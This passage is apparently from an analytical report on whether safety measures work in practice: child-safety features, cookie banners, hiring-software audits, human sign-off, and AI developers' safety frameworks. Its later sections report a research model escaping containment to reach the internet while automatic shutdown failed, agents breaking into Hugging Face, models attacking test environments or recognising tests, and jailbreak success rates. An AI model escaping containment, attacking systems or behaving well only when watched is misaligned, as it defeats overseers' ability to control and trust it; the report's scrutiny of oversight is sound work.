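Meta said that the report misrepresented its tools, and that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both sides could be right, because a few strong default settings might produce all of those improvements while most of the other tools did nothing. The researchers did not try to measure how often teenagers come to harm, and Meta's statement gave no figures that would let an outsider check its claim.

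### Four platforms in 2026

Several of the same researchers extended the method to Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They worked from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the Heat Initiative, a child-safety charity, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* (2026). They explain in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* that a feature passed only if it worked as described and a child could realistically use it. Of the 86 features, 35 passed.

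In *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, CNN reporter Clare Duffy describes three kinds of trial. The testers used the apps as an ordinary child would, then as a teenager trying to get round the restrictions, and finally as an adult trying to reach children. They did not test parental controls. The failure rates below come from her article, and the counts are calculated from those rates.

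| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| All four | 86 | 51 | 59% |

A chart in Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* lists 20 failures for Instagram and 10 for YouTube. The chart's counts for all platforms add up to 50, but the published total is 51.

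Of the 51 features that failed, nine were "missing" (the testers could not trigger them), 34 were "broken", and eight worked but were "buried" in the settings. On TikTok, a teenager's account that had searched for material on eating disorders received suggestions drawn from pro-anorexia communities. On Snapchat, an adult could find a child's account and message it, and the child saw the messages after accepting a friend request, with no warning. Many filters relied on lists of blocked words, which a misspelling could get past.

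A "missing" feature is the least certain kind of failure, because the tester may not have created the condition that should trigger it. The testers posted insults between two teenagers' accounts on Instagram and never saw the promised prompt to reconsider. Instagram replied that the prompt is not meant to appear when the two users follow each other. The testers could check this by repeating the insult between accounts that don't follow each other. Even if the prompt then appeared, a parent might reasonably ask why Instagram exempts users who follow each other, since classmates are likely to do so.

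Some "broken" features worked as the company had said they would. Meta's 2021 announcement said that Instagram stops adults from starting private conversations with teenagers who don't follow them, and in the 2026 tests it did. The researchers objected that the adult can reply without restriction once a teenager writes first. Meta answered that a teenager who writes first wants the contact. The rule does restrict what adults can do, so it is not strictly decoupled, but it is a weak protection against an adult who can persuade a child to write first.

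All four companies defended their features. Snapchat said that many findings came from deliberate attempts to bypass protections, which is not how people typically use the app. This is a fair objection to any claim about the average child, but a restriction on adult strangers is meant to stop the few who will try to get round it. YouTube cited a survey in which 84 percent of parents who had used its supervised accounts said the tools gave them confidence. Parents' confidence does not show that the tools work, and the audit had not tested parental controls. TikTok said that an internal review had confirmed its features work as intended, and Meta called the report "fundamentally flawed".

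### Whether "hard to find" is a failure

If the eight features that were only buried count as successes, 43 of the 86, or half, failed. The conclusion holds either way, but the meaning of the figure depends on how those eight are counted.

A buried setting can protect only the users who switch it on. But a company that cites the setting as evidence that its young users are safe is making a claim about all of them, including the many who will never open the menu. As an example of the effort involved, Fairplay reports that limiting Instagram's notifications to messages from people the user was connected with took 50 switches on ten different screens.

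Few people seem to use optional protections. Fewer than 1 percent of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent who used the monitoring tools, according to the California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), and fewer than 10 percent of teenagers' Instagram accounts had supervision switched on at the end of 2022. Awkward menus are probably only one reason, since some parents may not know about the tools or want them. The problem may be growing. LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* (2026) reports that the four largest platform companies have moved from protective defaults towards tools that users must operate themselves.

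Auditors would do better to report separately the share of features that work when switched on and the share of users who have them on. A single failure rate doesn't show whether a filter is broken or just switched off. Engineers have to repair a broken filter, but the company could switch on a working one for every child immediately.

### Refusing cookies

Cookie banners are unusually easy to test because the tester can press either button and compare the results. European law requires websites to ask before storing non-essential cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. If a site sets the same tracking cookies after "reject" as after "accept", the banner does not affect the tracking.

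*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) examined 1,426 European websites whose banners used a common advertising-industry standard. It found that 141 recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and 27 recorded consent after the visitor had refused. Advertisers who received these records had no way of knowing they were false.

In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues used software to visit about 97,000 websites popular in the European Union, make choices in their cookie banners and compare those choices with the cookies that followed. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4 percent probably went on collecting data after a refusal. The result is uncertain because the software had to infer what each cookie was for, and it will sometimes have mistaken a harmless one for a tracker.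 Some of these sites may also have set fewer trackers after a refusal, so the figure does not mean that the refuse button had no effect on all of them.

### How much a passed test covers

All these tests found failures with few resources. GAO needed little more than some websites, mailboxes and phones to prove that Energy Star would certify a product nobody had made, and no later success could disprove it. A pass is much less conclusive. If a tester sends 20 forbidden messages, a filter that misses 14 percent of such messages will still block them all about one time in twenty. A perfect score is even weaker evidence about kinds of messages the tester didn't try.

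Anyone who had submitted only the rejected fan, and not the air cleaner, would have concluded that Energy Star checked applicants' claims with outside laboratories.

Test results also go out of date. Instagram's block on messages from adult strangers failed in March 2025 and worked in the later audit. A company that knows which features researchers have tested can repair those and neglect the rest. If it can recognise a test account, it could also treat that account differently from a real child's, just as Volkswagen's software ran cars differently during emissions tests. Testers therefore need new accounts and new scenarios each time.

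Outsiders cannot test some measures at all. The researchers did not test two of Instagram's announced tools because they would have had to upload harmful material to see whether the app caught it. Meta could run that test on a closed copy of its own system, but parents would then have to trust the company's account of the result.

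## Reviews of AI hiring audits and of human sign-off on automated decisions

Hiring software is harder for outsiders to test than Instagram's settings, which anyone could test by opening an account. An applicant sees only their own result, and a researcher who sends in hundreds of invented applications still can't tell whether software or a recruiter rejected them. Lawmakers have mainly required employers to publish audits and required a person to approve what the software recommends. Both measures produce documents, and most of what is known about either comes from people who read them.

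### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software.

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank, classify or recommend job applicants or candidates for promotion. Under the accompanying rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Software that supplies 40 percent of a candidate's rating is therefore covered if two interviewers supply 30 percent each, but not if one interviewer supplies the other 60 percent.

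An employer with a covered tool has four duties:

1. Make sure that an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.
2. Publish a summary of the results on its website, including the number of applicants and the impact ratio for each group.
3. Publish the date on which it began using the tool.
4. Tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

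The auditor's main task is to calculate the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7 percent, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6 percent. White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. A small group's ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. In the same example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

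When a tool gives scores and leaves the employer to choose a cut-off, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's cut-off. For example, among 100 men and 100 women, 52 of the men and 48 of the women might score above the median. The auditor would report a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

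Local Law 144 does not bar an employer from using a tool that gets a bad audit result. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no specific action in response to an audit, though other laws against discrimination still apply. In another of the city's examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, and under Local Law 144 an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. By the test for causal role, having an audit can change whether an employer may use the tool, but the law does not make that permission depend on the result.

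### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

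The study does not show how many of those 267 employers were breaking the law. The roughly 95 percent without a published audit may use no hiring software, may have decided that their software falls outside the definition, may have put the report somewhere hard to find, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which from an employer's website. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

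When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Some of these employers may be right that the law does not apply. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or shops.

Employers have a reason to interpret the definition narrowly. An employer that expects a bad result may save money by not publishing an audit, because a low published ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case, which can cost much more than the fines. Fines reach $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation.

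The law did affect some decisions. One company told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but kept them out of hiring in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. A count of published audits would not include these employers, because an employer that does not use the tools has no audit to publish.

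### The contents of 116 audits

The city keeps no central list of audits, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every one they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs.

In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues, with an earlier and smaller set, had found only nine such ratios out of 386. The findings are more consistent than they seem, because each report contains many ratios, about 30 on average in Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports. If 9 in 386 ratios are low and they fall at random, a report with 30 ratios has about an even chance of containing at least one. It can therefore be accurate to report either that almost all the ratios pass or that half the audits have a failure.

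Both figures depend on applicants whose race and sex the auditor knew. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and several audits lacked it for far more people than they included. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the a applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

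s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

The city's example has 250 unclassified applicants. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected every one, it would have selected 170 of 640 Black applicants, and the ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27. Under this extreme assumption, which the researchers agree is unrealistic, 70 percent of the published ratios for which the calculation was possible could really be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28 percent. The published ratios may well be about right, but readers cannot confirm this.

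An auditor may also use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and about 16 percent of the reports relied on it. In at least one, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. Random scores favour no group, so an audit based on them would give a biased tool the same result as an unbiased one. This breaks the first link in the control chain, between condition and measurement, but the employer can still post the report on its careers page. Another audit that relied only on test data coloured every result green.

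Some of these faults come from the rules. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the software or what evidence to collect. The rules bar the auditor from having a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but the employer or vendor still chooses the auditor, as Gujarat's factories once did. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

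### The State Comptroller's review of the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, that it had received no new resources to enforce the law, and that few people had complained (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

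The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law in December 2025. The department had examined 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had written a workbook for such reviews but had not used it or consulted the city's technology office.

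The 17 are possible violations that nobody has fully investigated, and some may turn out not to be violations. They concern, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and where the company posted the results. On the other hand, the 32 companies had all published something. The review did not cover the far larger group of employers that published nothing, where the most serious violations would be.

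The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline and posing as people with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. If real callers fared as badly, the department would have received only about one complaint in four. Many applicants also would not have known that software had rejected them. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

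*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports the department's reply. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department said that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

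Those refusals leave a gap, because the people a biased tool rejects can't easily tell that it is biased. Wright and colleagues had thought the law did not let the department investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department could do so but rarely did.

The department has changed more than the law since then. According to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), employers had the same duties in August 2026 as in 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders only a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. But the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their hiring tools before he asks them to. Connecticut has passed a law that borrows from New York's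 and takes effect in October 2027. It requires employers to tell applicants about the software but does not require an audit.

### Rules that require a person to approve the decision

An employer can avoid being covered by Local Law 144 by giving a person's judgement at least as much weight as the software's. European data protection law similarly restricts decisions made solely by a machine, which gives companies a reason to add a human signature. Both rules are based on the assumption that the person really decides.

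In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some demand that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it, then blame that official when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to present evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review, before they use the algorithm.

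Experiments give him a good deal of support. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. When a usually reliable computer aid failed to point out an event, students who had the aid missed it 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students who worked without one. Experienced professionals also rely too much on computer advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80 to 20 percent.

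Other evidence suggests that reviewers can catch some of an algorithm's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave some wrong risk scores to staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, while the radiologists saw the suggestion together with an ambiguous image. Green's argument seems strongest for reviewers who have little information apart from the algorithm's output.

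### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, a large American health insurer, used software that compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the company would pay for. When the two didn't match, the software passed the claim to a company doctor to deny. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described approving denials in batches of 50.

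At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Some claims may have received more time than others, but spending two minutes on one claim in every hundred would have left no time to read the other 99.

Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said that the software checks the billing codes on common, low-cost procedures so that Cigna can pay doctors faster. Because the check happens after treatment, Cigna said, it denies nobody care, and patients and their doctors can resubmit a claim or appeal. This is a reasonable defence of the software, since a doctor who reads the file for ten minutes will probably reach the same answer if a code is plainly wrong. But it doesn't justify the doctor's signature, which indicated to patients and regulators that someone with medical training had considered the case. Appeals were unlikely to make up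 for this, since Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal.

### The EU AI Act's article on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

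These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 goes further than most of the policies Green examined, because it names overreliance as a danger and requires that overseers be able to reverse the output. For Sterz and colleagues, effective oversight also requires overseers who intend to reduce risk, which no design feature can ensure. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and does not require anyone to show that overseers catch errors. A company could provide the training and a working override button and still give each reviewer 2,000 cases a day, which leaves about 14 seconds per case in an eight-hour shift. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that breaches the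 duty to make oversight effective.

### Telling a working reviewer from a signature

The time a reviewer spends on each case is the easiest evidence to collect, because most software records when someone opens and closes a file. A doctor can't assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a time that short is strong evidence that nobody read it. A long time is only weak evidence that someone did, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

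The rate at which reviewers disagree with the software can be near zero either because they are rubber-stamping its decisions or because the software is good. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer who checks 500 cases has about a 61 percent chance of finding nothing to correct, and would then have the same record as a reviewer who approves everything unread.

A higher rate can mislead too. Suppose three reviewers at different insurers each check 1,000 denials, of which 20 are wrong:

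| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the software | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Wrong denials among those 20 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Denials withdrawn after a disagreement | 20 | 20 | 0 |

All three reviewers have the same disagreement rate, but only the first protects patients. The second objects to denials more or less at random. The insurer follows those objections, so this reviewer affects its decisions, but the objections are unrelated to which denials are wrong. The third finds nearly all the errors, but the insurer denies the claims anyway. A manager who set a target of 2 percent disagreement would make the second kind of reviewer more common.

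Filling in the middle row requires knowing which denials were wrong. An independent doctor could recheck a random sample, including cases where the reviewer agreed. The last row requires following each disagreement to see whether the decision changed or a supervisor restored it. It also helps to know how much extra work it takes to disagree. If agreement takes one click and disagreement takes a page of written reasons, a tired reviewer will agree more often, even in an organisation that honours every objection.

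### How far documents go

Documents are good evidence of what an organisation has promised, and reviewers can often find errors in them without access to the system. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54 percent of the audits because auditors had chosen different comparison groups. Some tables gave a selection rate that did not match the numbers of applicants beside it. The date of first use, which the law requires, was missing from 86 percent of the audits. Anyone could have found these faults by reading the audits carefully online, and the department could have done so before outside reviewers did.

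Documents are much weaker evidence of what an organisation did with a result. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023, but a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some of the other 12 employers may have seen a poor ratio and dropped the tool, as supporters of the audits hoped. They may equally have kept the tool and stopped publishing. Even where both reports exist, a better ratio in the second year could come from improved software or a different choice of applicants, and the reports rarely identify the version of the tool. Some employers also replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so a reader who arrived in 2024 could not have compared the two.

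## Reviews of AI developers' safety commitments

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly write their own safety rules, run their own tests and judge the results, whereas an employer in New York has to hire someone else to test its hiring software. The AI companies publish their rules in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counts 11 other companies that have followed it.

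### How a framework is meant to hold back a model

A typical framework has four steps:

1. Threshold: the company describes a capability that would make a model dangerous.
2. Evaluation: it tests whether a model has that capability.
3. Safeguard: if the model has it, or might have it, the company must add certain protections.
4. Decision: the company's leaders hold the model back until the protections are good enough.

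OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model that reaches the "High" level of a capability before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, the company must also do so during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

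A company can complete all four steps and still release a dangerous model. It might set the threshold too high, test without trying hard to bring out the model's abilities, or accept weak protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists features that recur in published frameworks, including conditions for halting development and an intention not to underestimate a model's capabilities in tests. Outsiders can use the paper to find out what companies have promised, but they need other evidence to learn whether a promise ever restrained a company.

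At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards. Top management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. To judge whether the group's advice affects decisions, an outsider would need to know when it advised against going ahead and what management did next. Even if management had accepted every recommendation, that would not show that the advice affected its decisions, because the group might have learned to recommend only what management would accept.

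### OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra is some of the best public evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It then began monitoring all work in which Astra used tools, whereas its rule for other advanced models covered only training and evaluation. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI announced the release on 3 September in its *Safety overview* (2026), and at first only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

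The extra monitoring is good evidence of a causal role, because OpenAI tied it to the evaluation and introduced it when the result came in. The delay is harder to attribute. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the early evidence about Astra and a break-in in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI might have slowed down after the break-in even without a threshold, just as the invented firm B might have held back its faulty releases without a review.

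OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors, and says the new security rules brought great cost and delays to its research. A firm that cared only about appearances would have avoided these burdens, although the estimates are OpenAI's own. Outsiders can check some of the effects on customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistakenly block legitimate work, even when it has nothing to do with cybersecurity. These errors annoy users but show them that some safeguard is running.

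The evaluation seems to have been serious. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These results made a quick release harder to justify, which is some reason to believe them, but a reputation for powerful models also attracts customers.

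There is much less evidence on whether the safeguards were good enough. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides when they do. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests designed by people or programs to get around its training, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If each attempt has an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Other layers of protection might well stop those requests. But an outsider can't tell from the word "sufficiently" what refusal rate would have kept Astra off the market.

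### The containment failure of September 2026

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that should have had no access to the live internet found a gap in the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company had a safety case for this kind of training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the safety case assumed the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

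According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The failure came at the last step of control, where the decision to stop the run should have taken effect. An inspection the day before would have found a monitor, an alert procedure and a shutdown mechanism.

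A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule that gives its teams 30 minutes after a highest-priority alert to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. If this alert had that priority, the run continued for about five times as long as the rule allowed.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models until 1 October. This is strong evidence that the company can stop valuable work. But it stopped after an actual escape, so the pause does not show that it would also have stopped after a bad evaluation result.

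The Hugging Face incident had exposed a different weakness. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in. It had focused its research monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run that used tools. If OpenAI is right, it had safeguards that worked but had not applied them where the hazard arose. The statement "OpenAI monitors its agents" would have been true, but a reader could not have learned of that gap from it.

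The company has since changed its approach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration. The Nimrod's history is a reason not to expect too much from the documents alone, but the September safety case at least contained assumptions specific enough to prove false. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

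In November, OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), training now takes place offline, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a research job stops producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The automatic stop matters more because the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, and in September it took two and a half hours for anyone to stop the run by hand. OpenAI could test the automatic stop by having a harmless program try to connect to the internet during a training run and checking whether the run ends.

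### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to commit the company to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new capability level and the required safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), in effect from 24 February, dropped that commitment. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

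Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if it paused and others didn't, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

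thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, are less critical. They point out that the commitment had never been unconditional. Since the second version, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. They fault the company for letting people believe that the commitment was firmer than that.

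The old commitment never led to a publicly known pause, so its effect is hard to judge. Indirect evidence suggests that parts of the policy did constrain Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, has emphasised how much effort the company put into the protections for its current level, ASL-3, and the company still commits to keeping them whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's argument about incentives also supports this view, because a company would have little reason to avoid declaring that it had reached a threshold if it expected to ignore the consequences.

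The change was largest for safeguards that Anthropic had not yet built. Protection against theft of its models by hostile states is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the old policy would also have required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy raises the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and replaces the requirement with a recommendation.

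In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments". Anthropic may conclude in a Risk Report that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptably high and still go ahead. If one of its reasons is that its own model adds little to the danger, its board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. A bad finding can therefore require extra approval, but the policy, like Local Law 144, does not require anyone to stop.

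Williams and Freund nevertheless prefer an honest policy to a commitment that Anthropic would not have kept. Their argument is reasonable, and by the definitions used for organisations, the change removes a likely case of policy-practice decoupling. But it does so by weakening the policy to match the practice, which makes the documents more accurate without making the models safer. Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and usually decides what to leave out of its reports.

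Six months later the two companies had partly reversed positions. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report. A report that long takes a lot of work, but it would be better evidence of restraint if Anthropic had said in advance which findings would make it pause.

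Frequent revision makes safety commitments harder to check. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy between February and the end of May 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August while applying it to Astra. A reviewer has to find out which version was in force on the day of a decision before checking whether the company followed it.

### Scores for frameworks and for models

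Several groups grade developers' safety efforts, and their grades can measure different things. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published scores for 12 companies' frameworks, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Its researchers read the documents for features such as numerical limits on risk and clear conditions for a pause, so the scores measure what the frameworks say. Under such a method, a company should lose points for deleting a promise it would never have kept and can gain points by adding one, even if its conduct stays the same.

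The *AI Safety Index*, published by the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, also covers companies' conduct. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on areas including their safety frameworks, tests for dangerous capabilities and information sharing. No company received more than a C+. The experts relied on public material and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so they could penalise a company for not publishing test results but could not observe how it decided what to do with those results.

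Developers also publish safety scores for their models, which customers may read as labels. To investigate what such scores measure, Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) gave each of dozens of models a capability score based on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, including results on popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. On those tests, a company could report progress on safety merely because it had built a more capable model. Scores on other tests, such as those for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), did not improve with capability.

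The models in that study are now old, and developers have added tests that measure conduct more directly. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard or impossible security tasks in a simulated setting, where a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. General capability does not explain this improvement well, because a more capable model should find break-ins easier. But Astra might have recognised the test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it was probably being tested. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would get an excellent score, as Volkswagen's cars did in laboratory emissions tests.

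### What California and the European Union can enforce

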